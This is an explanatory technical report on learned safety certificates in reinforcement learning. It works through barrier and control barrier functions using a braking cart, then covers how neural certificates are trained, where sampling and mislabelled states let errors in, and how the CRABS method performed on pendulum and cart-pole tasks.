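# Learned safety certificates in reinforcement learning and why approximate validity gives no guarantee

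## What does a safety certificate promise?

A safety certificate is a mathematical function used to prove that a controlled machine will never enter a state its designer has ruled out. It assigns a number to every state the machine can be in. If those numbers meet a few conditions, engineers can prove with a short argument that the machine will always stay safe, without simulating its future. They have used such functions on cars, quadrotors and walking robots.

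Interest in safety certificates has grown with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A high reward is not evidence of safety. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) points out that a program learning to drive may get a higher reward by going faster, which raises its chance of hitting someone. A certificate would prove that the learned behavior is safe. But certificates are hard to find by hand, so researchers now train neural networks to serve as certificates. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) describes the results as approximate. Such a network meets the conditions for a certificate in most of the states tested. How much of the proof still holds when the conditions fail in some states depends on how the proof works.

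### A cart, a limit and a point of no return

A cart moves on a straight track with a limit at 10 metres. Its *state*, the numbers that describe it now, is its position p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second. The *action* is an acceleration u between −2 and +2 metres per second squared. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action from the state, and the *dynamics* are the law that gives the resulting state. The *unsafe set* is the set of states the designer says the cart must never reach, which here means every state with p above 10. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) uses this system, without the numbers, as its motivating example.

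Distance from the limit is a poor guide to danger here. Under full braking, a cart moving at speed v needs v²/4 metres to stop, so at 4 metres per second it needs 4 metres. At position 9 and that speed, it is still a metre short of the limit but will overrun it even under full braking. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state *irrecoverable* if it is safe now but certain to lead to an unsafe state under every policy. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) calls a state k-irrecoverable if the system must enter the unsafe set within k time steps. With steps of one second, the cart at position 9 is 1-irrecoverable, because even full braking carries it to 12 metres. At position 7 and the same speed, it is 2-irrecoverable, because full braking carries it to the 10-metre limit after one second and to 11 metres after two.

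*Human-AI Safety* (2024) identifies the fundamental problem of safety-critical control as the possibility that an action that violates no safety constraint now will make a later failure unavoidable. Excessive speed is one cause. Derajić notes in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) that a robot may also be facing the wrong way or be too close to a moving object. The designer supplies a list of unsafe states but usually has no list of irrecoverable ones, and a certificate has to exclude both.

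### Three conditions and a proof by induction

Suppose first that time moves in steps and the policy is fixed, so that each state x has one successor, f(x). A function h is a *barrier certificate* if

1. h(x) ≥ 0 at every state where the system can start;
2. h(x) < 0 at every unsafe state;
3. whenever h(x) ≥ 0, also h(f(x)) ≥ 0.

The states with h(x) ≥ 0 form the *certified set*. Some authors, including Dawson and colleagues, reverse the sign and make h negative on the certified set. This report keeps the convention above and converts their results to it. The third condition, called the *invariance condition*, makes the certified set *forward invariant*, which means that every trajectory starting in the set stays in it.

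Safety follows from these conditions by induction. The system starts in state x₀ and then passes through states x₁, x₂ and so on. The first condition gives h(x₀) ≥ 0. If h(xₜ) ≥ 0 at some time t, the third condition gives h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ 0. Therefore h(xₜ) ≥ 0 at every time t. The second condition makes h negative on all unsafe states, so the system never visits one.

The argument uses the first condition once, at the start, but it uses the third at every state the system passes through, so a run of a million steps relies on it a million times. If the third condition fails at xₜ, the proof does not cover xₜ₊₁ or any later state, though the system may still stay safe.

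Strictly, the condition has to hold only at states the system can reach, but certificates are meant to avoid the work of finding those states. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004), which introduced barrier certificates to safety verification, gives as a main advantage that the method computes no reachable sets. The condition is therefore usually required to hold across the whole certified set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) writes validity as a single logical formula that begins "for all x". The formula is false if a condition fails at even one state, called a counterexample, so no number of successful tests can prove it.

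For the cart, let the policy be to brake fully whenever the cart is moving towards the limit and to do nothing otherwise. A valid certificate is

h(p, v) = 10 − p − v²/4 when v > 0, and h(p, v) = 10 − p when v ≤ 0.

Here h is the distance left minus the distance needed to stop. It is negative whenever p exceeds 10, so the second condition holds. The third also holds. As the cart brakes, its position rises by exactly as much as its stopping distance falls, so h does not change. If the cart is standing still or rolling away from the limit, h stays the same or rises. Suppose the cart starts at position 6 with speed 4, where h = 10 − 6 − 4 = 0, the lowest value the certificate allows. One second later it is at position 9 with speed 2, and h = 10 − 9 − 1 = 0. After another second it stops exactly at the 10-metre limit, again with h = 0.

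The obvious alternative, h₀ = 10 − p, meets the first two conditions for any cart that starts short of the limit, but it fails the third. At position 9 and speed 4, h₀ = 1, and after one second of full braking, h₀ = −2. Chen and colleagues call a function "valid" if it meets all three conditions and a "candidate" if it meets only the first two. Changing h₀ to h follows a general pattern in Derajić's work, where the safety function is a plain distance minus a nonnegative correction for what the machine's dynamics make impossible.

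### The condition in continuous time

Real carts do not move in one-second jumps. In continuous time the third condition becomes a limit on how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. (Many papers allow any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero.) Well inside the certified set, h is large and may drop quickly. Close to the boundary it may drop only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not drop at all.

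If the inequality holds at every state, a certificate value h that starts at zero or above never becomes negative, so the system stays safe. The product e^(αt)h changes at the rate e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which is never negative under the inequality. The product therefore never falls below its initial value h(0), which gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

An older version of the condition only forbids h to fall on the boundary, where h = 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces it to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The theorem requires that the gradient of h, its slope in each direction of the state space, not vanish on the boundary. Without this requirement, a system can satisfy the boundary condition and still leave the certified set. Suppose a point moves steadily to the right along a line, dx/dt = 1, and h = −x³, so the certified set is everything at or left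 of zero. At zero the rate of change of h is −3x² = 0, which satisfies the boundary condition, yet the point crosses zero. Prajna and Jadbabaie's theorem uses the boundary condition without the gradient requirement, and Ames and colleagues admit that an earlier statement of the main theorem on control barrier functions also omitted it. The inequality with −αh rules out this example, because just left of zero h falls faster than any constant α allows. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan) gives this as a reason to state the condition over the whole domain, where the gradient requirement is no longer needed.

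A related certificate, the *Lyapunov function*, proves stability, the property that a system settles at a chosen point. It is a generalised energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never increases along the dynamics. If it strictly decreases away from the target, the system must come to rest there. The theory is more than a century old, and barrier certificates use its main idea of proving something about all trajectories without solving for any of them. Every Lyapunov function also supplies barrier certificates, because a system whose energy cannot rise cannot leave a region of low energy. This restricts the system more than safety requires because, as Ames and colleagues observe, it also traps the system in every smaller energy region, when the designer only wanted to keep it out of one bad area.

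### Leaving the action open

A barrier certificate judges one fixed policy. In reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, and it is more useful to know whether some safe action exists at each state. A *control barrier function* (CBF) is a certificate with that weaker invariance condition. For a system whose state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, it reads

sup over allowed u of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

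The expression after "sup" is the rate of change of h under action u, where ∇h is the gradient of h, and the supremum is the best rate any allowed action can achieve. The certified set therefore depends on which actions are allowed. The cart could stop from almost anywhere with unlimited brakes, but its brakes are limited to 2 metres per second squared, so the certified set is smaller.

Given a CBF, a *safety filter* can sit between any policy and the machine. At each moment it takes the action the policy proposes and replaces it with the nearest allowed action that satisfies the inequality. In the form printed in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), the filter solves

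minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over allowed u, subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

This is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in u. Computers can solve small quadratic programs fast enough to run inside a control loop. The program does not change an action from the policy that already satisfies the inequality.

When the cart is moving at 2 metres per second and α = 1 per second, the inequality becomes u ≤ h − 2. Suppose the policy always proposes full acceleration, +2.

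| Position | h | Accelerations that satisfy the condition | Filter's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | −2 to +2 | +2 |
| 7 | 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | −2 to −1 | −1 |
| 9 | 0 | −2 only | −2 |
| 9.5 | −0.5 | none | no solution |

The last row shows a state from which the cart cannot recover. Meeting the condition would require braking at 2.5, but the cart can brake at only 2. A filter that keeps h at or above zero never lets the cart reach this state.

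The table also shows why definitions differ on where the inequality must hold. Chen and colleagues and Vertovec and colleagues require it on the certified set, and the cart's h satisfies this requirement. Ames and colleagues require it across a whole domain, which may extend beyond the certified set. This lets them also show that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system just outside the certified set, the filter steers it back. The filter can't do this for the cart, because outside the certified set the brakes can at best hold h constant at a negative value.

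The filter fails with the naive h₀ = 10 − p. The rate of change of h₀ is −v, which does not depend on u, so no action affects the inequality. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that this holds even when the actuators have unlimited power. Standard methods handle such constraints by using further derivatives of h, but they do not fix a set that contains irrecoverable states. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) gives a braking example of this. When the filter's optimisation first had no solution, doubling a tuning parameter from 4 to 8 restored one only temporarily, and even maximum braking from the start did not keep the system safe.

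In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested a filter of this family on a modified F-16, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and location even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The filter blends the pilot's command with a prepared escape manoeuvre, giving the manoeuvre more weight as the aircraft approaches the boundary, and doesn't solve a quadratic program. The system computes its certificate in flight by simulating where the manoeuvre would lead, rather than learning it. The flights are therefore good evidence that filters can run on fast-moving hardware, but they have no bearing on learned certificates.

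### Safety at every state, or on average

Much of what goes by the name of safe reinforcement learning aims at something else. The common framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each step carries a cost c as well as a reward, and the policy must satisfy

E[Σ γᵗ c(xₜ, uₜ)] ≤ d.

The left side is the expected total cost of a run, with later costs discounted by a factor γ, and d is a budget. Zhao and colleagues reported in 2023 that most early work enforced either such a budget or a limit on the probability of a violation. A *statewise* constraint instead requires the cost to stay below its limit at every step. Their example is a robot that may release a glass only over a stable surface, where a single release in mid-air is a failure even if the average cost is low.

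Suppose a collision costs 1 and ends the run, nothing else has a cost, and the limit on expected cost is 0.05. A policy that crashes in one run out of 25 has an expected cost of at most 0.04, so it satisfies the constraint. The policy may crash every time from one starting position and never from the others, because the expected cost is an average over starting positions too. The main objection in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) is that a constraint on expected cost does not determine which states are safe. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection about individual steps within a run.

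Limiting the average cost and requiring safety at every state coincide when costs are never negative and the budget is exactly zero, because the average can then meet the budget only if violations have probability zero. Zhang and colleagues apply this state by state, since the total future cost from a state is zero exactly when the policy stays safe from there on. This requires one constraint for every state, infinitely many in all, which their algorithm handles by training another network to set a separate penalty for each state. A barrier certificate also sets its conditions state by state, without an average that could mask a few bad states.

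### From checked states to unchecked ones

A certificate must also hold at infinitely many states, but a computer can evaluate h at only finitely many. The *Lipschitz constant*, a bound on how fast a function can change per unit of distance, lets a check at one state cover nearby states. A function h has Lipschitz constant L in a region if |h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y there. For the cart at speeds up to 4, the slope of h is 1 in the direction of position and at most 2 in the direction of velocity, so L = √5, or about 2.24. If h = 1 at some state, then h cannot be negative at any state in the region within 1/2.24, or about 0.45, of it. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to time when they check a predicted trajectory at a finite set of moments and bound the error in between. The invariance condition can be checked in the same way, using a Lipschitz constant for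 the whole expression dh/dt + αh.

The cart's certificate fits on one line because braking distance has a formula. Few machines have a certificate this simple. The standard general method, Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, solves a partial differential equation over the state space. Chen and colleagues put its practical limit at about four state dimensions because the computation grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Derajić's methods produce candidate certificates for systems with up to 13 dimensions by training a neural network to approximate the equation's solution.

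## How is a neural network trained to be a certificate, and where does error enter?

Few machines have a certificate as simple as the cart's, and Dawson and colleagues write that designing one by hand takes intuition and luck. The main automatic alternative was *sum-of-squares programming*, which searches for a polynomial h that turns each certificate condition into a sum of squared polynomials. Such a sum cannot be negative anywhere, so a successful search proves the conditions at every state. But the method requires polynomial dynamics, often has numerical problems when it must also find a controller, and needs much more computation as the state grows. A general polynomial of degree 6 has 924 coefficients in 6 variables and 18,564 in 12. Doubling the number of inputs to a neural network only doubles the weights in its first layer, and a large enough network can approximate any continuous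 function. However, the structure of an ordinary network does not ensure that it satisfies the conditions, so training has to push it towards them.

### From every state to a sample of states

The task is to find a function h such that

cᵢ(x, h) ≤ 0 for every state x and every condition i,

where cᵢ is positive when h breaks condition i at x, and larger the worse the violation. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes the network's parameters in small steps that lower a single number, called the loss. It cannot handle infinitely many constraints. Dawson and colleagues describe two changes that make the problem fit. A penalty, max(cᵢ, 0), replaces each constraint, so that a state costs nothing if the condition holds there. The training program then evaluates the penalties at N randomly sampled states and averages them. The result is the *empirical certificate loss*:

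loss = Σᵢ (λᵢ/N) Σⱼ max(cᵢ(xⱼ, h), 0).

The weights λᵢ set how much each condition counts, and engineers tune them by trial and error. For a barrier certificate with a fixed policy, the loss is the sum of three terms:

- λ₁ times the mean of max(−h(x), 0) over sampled states labelled safe;
- λ₂ times the mean of max(h(x), 0) over sampled states labelled unsafe;
- λ₃ times the mean of max(−dh/dt − αh(x), 0) over all sampled states.

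The safe-state term pushes h up to zero or more at states the certified set should contain. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin et al., 2023) explains that without this term, training can end with a very small or even empty certified set. For example, the constant function h = −1 is negative at every unsafe state and cannot violate the invariance condition at a certified state, because it certifies no states.

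The unsafe-state term is meant to make h negative, as the condition requires, but its penalty already vanishes at h = 0. To correct this, So and colleagues add a small margin ε and penalise max(h(x) + ε, 0).

The last term, the invariance condition, has to hold only on the certified set. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) applies such terms to the whole state space, because the certified set is unknown until training has produced h. Qin, Weng and Gao (2022), in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, trained certificates for simulated cars with a similar three-term loss, and called the loss only a heuristic for finding candidates.

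### A satellite that must keep its distance

In an example from Dawson and colleagues, one satellite, the chaser, must stay near another, the target. It has to be more than 0.25 units away to avoid a collision and less than 1.5 units away to keep the target in view. The state has six dimensions, three for the chaser's position relative to the target and three for its velocity. The action is a thrust in three directions. The certificate is a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each and about 68,000 adjustable parameters. The researchers draw 100,000 states uniformly from a box and label them safe or unsafe.

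The two label terms have the form above, each with a weight of 100. The invariance term has a weight of 1 and works through the safety filter. At each sampled state, a relaxed version of the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² + 10,000r, subject to dh/dt ≥ −0.1h − r and r ≥ 0.

Here u₀ is the thrust given by a standard linear controller, and r is the amount by which the filter relaxes the invariance condition. r is zero if a moderate change of thrust satisfies the condition, and positive otherwise. The loss includes the mean of r over the samples, so training favours functions for which the filter has a solution. The printed program sets no limit on thrust. For machines with limited actuators, Dawson and colleagues add the limits as constraints, and r then also includes any relaxation needed because of those limits.

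The training loss weights a shortfall in the invariance condition at most a hundredth as heavily as an equally large error at a labelled state, although the safety proof requires that condition to hold at every moment of a run. As evidence that training worked, Dawson and colleagues show a cross-section in which h separates the safe and unsafe regions, and one trajectory that respects both distance limits. Neither is enough to determine whether the invariance condition holds between the samples.

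### Training the policy at the same time

The spacecraft filter derives its action from h, so there is no separate policy to train. If the policy is itself a network π, the rate of change of h is ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)), where f gives the rate of change of the state, so it depends on both networks. Each step of gradient descent adjusts both, and the invariance penalty can fall because h changes or because the policy picks a better action. The policy can learn from the certificate conditions without a reward. If there is a reward, or an expert to imitate, engineers add a term for it to the loss.

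Training the controller and certificate together can certify more states than training the certificate alone. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, tested this on a simulated pendulum with a related certificate that also bounds the effect of disturbances. In the plane of angle and angular velocity, the region that a verification program could confirm had an area of 8.2 before training, 10.8 when they trained only the certificate and 12.5 when they trained the controller too.

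A jointly trained policy must also keep its actions within the machine's limits. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) computes each action by solving a small quadratic program over the allowed actions. The policy network only shapes the program's objective, so the action stays within the limits whatever the network learns.

### Few samples and a forgiving average

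In six dimensions, 100,000 samples are not many. Arranged in an even grid, they would give 100,000^(1/6), or about 6.8, points per axis, and halving the spacing would take 2⁶ = 64 times as many points, or 6.4 million. The smallest box that contains the chaser's permitted region is 3 units wide along each position axis, so neighbouring grid points would be about 0.44 apart. The forbidden ball around the target has a radius of 0.25. If the samples are uniform over that box, only about 240 of the 100,000 fall inside the ball, and these have to cover every velocity.

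Dawson and colleagues warn that zero empirical loss is only statistical evidence that a certificate is valid. There is also no general theory of how many samples are enough. They cite a proof that the volume of the region where a trained certificate fails shrinks to zero as the training set grows, but the proof covers only systems already known to be stable.

Experiments with simpler conditions directly show failures between samples. In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) trained networks to fit data and required a slope or curvature to be nonnegative everywhere. Like the invariance condition, this requirement is an inequality on derivatives. In one test with a fixed grid of samples, the penalty fell to zero while the slope was still negative between grid points. Another test used 10,000 new points at every training step, but the worst violation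 under the penalty method was still about 0.002 in two dimensions and 0.02 in three.

Even a large violation at a sampled state may barely change the loss. Suppose h breaks the invariance condition by 0.5 at one of the 100,000 sampled states and satisfies it at all the others. With a weight of 1, this adds 0.5/100,000 = 0.000005 to the mean loss. A violation of 0.000005 at every sampled state would add the same amount. An engineer who watches only the loss cannot tell these cases apart, and a program that stops training once the loss is below 0.00001 would stop in both.

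Some training methods therefore give bad states more weight. Vertovec and colleagues add an extra penalty for the unsafe samples with the highest values of h. Junnarkar and colleagues search for violations, because a region of them can be so thin that uniform sampling misses it. Their program starts from random points, follows the gradient towards worse violations, and trains on the worst points it finds through a separate loss term. Training can also use counterexamples from a verifier. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) adds a loss term that encourages a small Lipschitz constant, so that h can change less between samples. These methods make violations rarer, but the loss still covers only finitely many points.

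### Losses that cover whole regions

In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026) train on whole regions of states instead of sampled states. Their program passes each region through the network and, after each layer, computes a set guaranteed to contain every possible output. For the unsafe region, this gives an upper bound on h, and the loss penalises the bound if it is not negative. For the invariance condition, the program covers the boundary h = 0 with small pieces and bounds dh/dt on each. Since every bound holds for all states in its region, a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

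They ran the method ten times on each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state dimensions, and every run produced a proof. Dawson and colleagues' warning about zero loss therefore applies to losses computed from samples, but not to every way of training a certificate. However, the benchmarks all have known equations and no actions to choose, so they are easier than a typical reinforcement learning problem.

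Training can also prove a certificate valid if the network is restricted to monotone functions, which never decrease when any coordinate rises. The values of such a function at the lowest and highest corners of a box bound its values everywhere inside. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses monotone networks for both the certificate and the policy, and trains them with losses that prove the certificate valid when they reach zero. The restriction limits which functions the networks can represent.

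### When the loss does not reach zero

Such proofs require a loss of exactly zero, and gradient descent may stall before reaching it, even if a valid certificate exists. If the loss is still positive after a set number of passes through the data, *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) resets the network's parameters and starts again. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* recommends training on stricter conditions than the proof needs. If training requires h ≤ −0.1 at unsafe states and falls short by 0.05, then h is still at most −0.05 there, which satisfies the proof's condition.

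The network may also be too small to represent any valid certificate. Qin and colleagues assume that theirs is large enough, but they found that strongly non-convex safe regions are hard to learn, such as those that arise when a car has to slow down before a sharp corner. Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared three architectures under four settings each. On a benchmark with non-polynomial dynamics, the single-layer network failed in every run, while the deepest succeeded in up to 90% of runs.

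A bigger network can do worse. On a four-dimensional linear benchmark, the single-layer network always succeeded, while the deepest succeeded only 30% to 50% of the time. A network may fail because it is too small or badly trained, or it may be valid but the computed bounds are too loose to prove it.

### Terms that compete

A penalty has no effect where its condition already holds. If the loss also contains another term, such as one for fitting data, that term can push the function back into violation, and the penalty acts only after that happens. Wiedemann and colleagues call this *constraint drift*. When they used ordinary penalties to train 100 networks to fit noisy data with an increasing function, only 2 had no violations on a grid of 10,000 points.

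The remedy is to add a second network whose output is always positive. Training pulls the first network's slope towards this output. The match is never perfect, so some pull remains even where the slope is already positive. With this change, all 100 runs passed the same check, but they fit the data slightly worse.

The same researchers also tried a barrier certificate with fixed dynamics and no data to fit. With ordinary penalties, a small network satisfied the conditions on the test grid after about 2,000 steps, then stopped changing because the loss was zero. The new method did worse, succeeding only when its second network was of intermediate size. Constraint drift is therefore mainly a danger when the loss combines a certificate condition with another goal, as it does when a policy learns from a reward at the same time.

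A loss term meant to improve the certificate can also introduce error. One such term, discussed by So and colleagues, rewards a large certified set. It is positive for every valid certificate, even the one with the largest possible set, so training can lower the total loss by making the set slightly too large and accepting some violations.

A trained policy can violate actuator limits in the same way when they are only a penalty in the loss. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, tested SABLAS, an earlier method that trains a policy and certificate jointly and uses such a penalty. Its policy stayed within the limits for the whole episode in only about 53% of test episodes. Their own method imposes the limits as hard bounds in the filter and stayed within them in every episode, but it reached the goal in 71% of episodes,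 compared with 89% for SABLAS. Vertovec and colleagues instead train on the labels first and add the invariance condition later.

### Wrong labels

The safe and unsafe labels may themselves be wrong. For example, the cart at position 9 with speed 4 is in an irrecoverable state, but a label based only on position marks it as safe, so the loss penalizes h < 0 there. The cart will cross the limit however it brakes, and h must be negative beyond the limit, so h must violate the invariance condition somewhere along the way. No network can satisfy all three conditions with this label, regardless of its size or training.

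According to So and colleagues, if the labelled safe set is too large, the learned certified set is also too large, and h breaks the invariance condition. If the labelled set is too small, training may produce a valid certificate, but one that rules out many harmless states. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis would give the exact safe set, but it also yields a certificate, which leaves nothing to learn. *GCBF+* (2024), a method for groups of robots, uses simulation instead, labelling a state safe only if the simulated trajectory from there stays safe for a fixed time. When that time was too short, the safety rate fell sharply.

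Vamsi and colleagues measured the labelling error for a small simulated race car. They sampled 12,000 states around an obstacle and simulated 22 emergency manoeuvres from each, such as braking hard while steering left. They labelled a state safe if at least one manoeuvre avoided the obstacle for 1.5 seconds. In 2.60% of the states outside the obstacle, all 22 manoeuvres hit it within that time. The figure was 0.34% at speeds below 1 metre per second and 4.37% above 4 metres per second, so labels based on distance alone are least accurate at high speeds, where a crash does the most harm.

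After training on the better labels, the network still gave a positive value to 1.70% of the unsafe states held back for testing. Counting a state as safe only if its value was at least 0.2 removed these errors, though only for the test set.

Labels taken from recorded behaviour introduce other errors. Qin and colleagues label the states that a trained driving policy visits as safe, and label a sampled state as unsafe if most of its nearest neighbours are not safe states. This labels some states unsafe only because the policy never visited them. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) examines a method that applies actions to an expert's states and labels the resulting states unsafe. On a pendulum, the expert's states were close together, so many of the states labelled unsafe were right beside safe ones.

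A partly trained certificate can mislabel the remaining states if it calls a state safe whenever some action leads to a state with positive h. *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data* (2025) explains that if the training data do not cover a state, they probably do not cover all its successors either, so the certificate's values at the uncovered successors are unreliable. The proposed rule accepts a new safe label only if some action leads to a state that the data already show to be safe. An agent that learns while it explores has a related problem, because its own estimates become its training targets.

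### Estimated rates of change

The invariance term needs dh/dt. With known equations, a program can compute it exactly by differentiating the network. Qin and colleagues assume only a simulator, and estimate the rate from two successive states x and x′ a time Δt apart:

dh/dt ≈ (h(x′) − h(x))/Δt.

This is the average rate over the step, which may differ from the rate at x. Suppose the cart is at position 8.02 with speed 2, so h = 0.98, and the policy brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The true rate of change of h is −1. With α = 1, the condition requires a rate of at least −0.98, so the state violates it. After 0.1 seconds the cart is at position 8.215 with speed 1.9, where h = 0.8825, so the estimated rate is −0.975. This estimate satisfies the condition, so the penalty is zero even though the true rate violates it. The error here is proportional to Δt, so a shorter time step reduces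 it.

Randomness in the dynamics adds a different error. Certificates for random systems typically constrain the expected value of h at the next state. If a program samples a single successor and applies the penalty to it, the average penalty is too high. Suppose that one successor breaks the condition by 1, another satisfies it with 1 to spare, and both are equally likely. The condition holds on average, so the right penalty is zero, but the single-sample penalty averages 0.5. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) averages h over several simulated successors of each state. This reduces the error, but the trained function may still not be a valid certificate, so a monitor checks for violations while the system runs.

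With a learned model of the dynamics, a program can compute rates by differentiating the model instead of estimating them from successive states, but the computed rates are only as accurate as the model. In the race car experiments, the learned model's predicted position was off by a median of 8.5 centimetres after one second.

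## How does an agent learn a certificate while it explores?

A reinforcement learning agent usually starts without equations for its dynamics and learns what its actions do by trying them. It cannot check the invariance condition unless it can predict the next state. The policy also changes throughout training, and any update can invalidate its barrier certificate. The data come from the agent's own behaviour, so they are densest where the agent already goes and missing in the places a certificate should keep it out of.

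Researchers have taken two main approaches. In the first, the agent learns a model of the dynamics and trains a certificate on the model's predictions, so that it can foresee a failure without experiencing one. In the second, the agent learns from experience, without a model, how long it can stay safe from each state, and uses that estimate as the certificate.

### A certificate that grows with the data

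In 2021 Luo and Ma presented CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL), which was meant to avoid every violation during training. Earlier methods learned what was unsafe by comparing safe trajectories with unsafe ones, and they needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories on a simple pendulum with a two-dimensional state. CRABS starts from the designer's list of unsafe states and a policy that is safe but earns little reward. It then repeatedly collects data, updates the model of the dynamics, trains a certificate for the current policy, and improves the policy while keeping it certified.

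The certificate has the form

h(x) = 1 − softplus(f(x) − f(x₀)) − B(x),

where f is a neural network, x₀ is the starting state and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. At the starting state the softplus term is log 2, or about 0.69, so h is about 0.31 and the first condition holds whatever f is. B is a fixed function that is near zero at safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones, which makes h negative at unsafe states, again whatever f is. Training therefore needs no safe and unsafe labels and has only the invariance condition left to satisfy.

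The formula printed for the experiments is slightly less strict. For a limit θₘₐₓ on an angle θ, it sets B = max(0, 100(|θ|/θₘₐₓ − 1)), which is zero at the limit and reaches 1 only when the angle is 1% beyond it. With a limit of 1.5 radians, h can be positive at unsafe angles up to 1.515 radians, so the second condition is not guaranteed in that narrow range.

For the invariance condition, CRABS looks for the worst case,

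C = the maximum of −h(x′) over all certified states x and all predicted next states x′.

If C is zero or less, no certified state has a predicted successor outside the certified set. Gradient descent can lower C by changing h, but it first needs the state where the maximum occurs. To search for that state, CRABS keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them with the *Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm*. Each candidate takes a small step in the direction that increases the violation, plus random noise. A rule for accepting or rejecting these steps makes the candidates gather where violations are large. With the settings used, a candidate is about 20 times as likely to be at a state whose violation is 0.1 larger.

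Luo and Ma preferred this to plain gradient steps because many gradient searches tend to end at the same state. The candidates also carry over from one training step to the next, since h changes little between steps. But the search is approximate, so the true maximum may lie in a narrow region that no candidate has reached. In that case, the program's estimate of C is too low.

CRABS predicts next states with an *ensemble* of five networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. The proof requires a region that is certain to contain the true next state. CRABS uses just the five predictions, which Luo and Ma call a coarse approximation of such a region. Suppose the five predicted next states have h between 0.02 and 0.06. The current state passes the check, but if the true next state lies slightly outside the range of predictions and has h = −0.01, the agent leaves the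 certified set. The five networks also learn from the same data, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

While exploring, the agent samples 100 actions from a noisy version of its policy and takes one whose predicted next states are all in the certified set. If there is none, it takes the certified policy's action. If the invariance condition holds and the predictions cover the true next state, the agent never leaves the certified set, by the same induction as before.

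CRABS then trains the policy to earn more reward, using a modified version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It adds training steps that lower C by changing the policy instead of h. These steps push the new policy to respect the certificate, but the agent uses that policy as the fallback without a proof that it does.

If the certified set never grew, the agent could explore only the states certified at the start. CRABS therefore adds a small penalty, the mean of max(ĥ(x) − h(x), 0), where ĥ is the certificate from the previous cycle and h is the new one. The penalty discourages h from excluding states that ĥ covered. The set also tends to grow as the models improve, because their five predictions move closer together and fewer successors have to stay inside the set. However, removing an irrecoverable state that the old certificate wrongly included raises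 the penalty, a drawback that So and colleagues also found in terms that reward a large certified set.

### Zero violations on four tasks

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on four tasks involving either a pendulum or a pole hinged to a moving cart. In three of them, the best policy has to operate close to the safety limits.

| Task | State dimensions | Safety limits | Highest reward for |
|---|---|---|---|
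| Upright | 2 | Pole within 1.5 radians (86°) of vertical | Keeping the pole upright |
| Tilt | 2 | Same as Upright | Holding the pole at 0.41 radians (24°), the largest angle it can hold |
| Move | 4 | Pole within 0.2 radians (11°), cart within 0.9 of the centre | Moving the cart far from the centre |
| Swing | 4 | Pole within 1.5 radians, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Swinging the pole to large angles |

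CRABS had no violations in four runs of each task. All four baselines (SAC, Constrained Policy Optimization, RecoveryRL and SQRL) had many, in some cases several hundred, though SAC earned the most reward on Move and Swing. A version of CRABS with a handcrafted certificate instead of a trained one also had many violations and earned little reward, so the fallback policy and the learned models were not enough without a suitable certificate.

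The count of zero violations excludes the run that produced the initial policy. Luo and Ma ran ordinary SAC for 100,000 steps and took the first intermediate policy that was safe. On Move and Swing, they also trained the first models on 500 safe trajectories. Among the baselines, SAC and Constrained Policy Optimization also received a safe initial policy, and the other two received 40,000 steps of free data that included unsafe trajectories. The comparison is reasonable, but it concerns learning from a safe start rather than from scratch. Even after sixteen runs without a violation, the next run could still have a modest chance of one.

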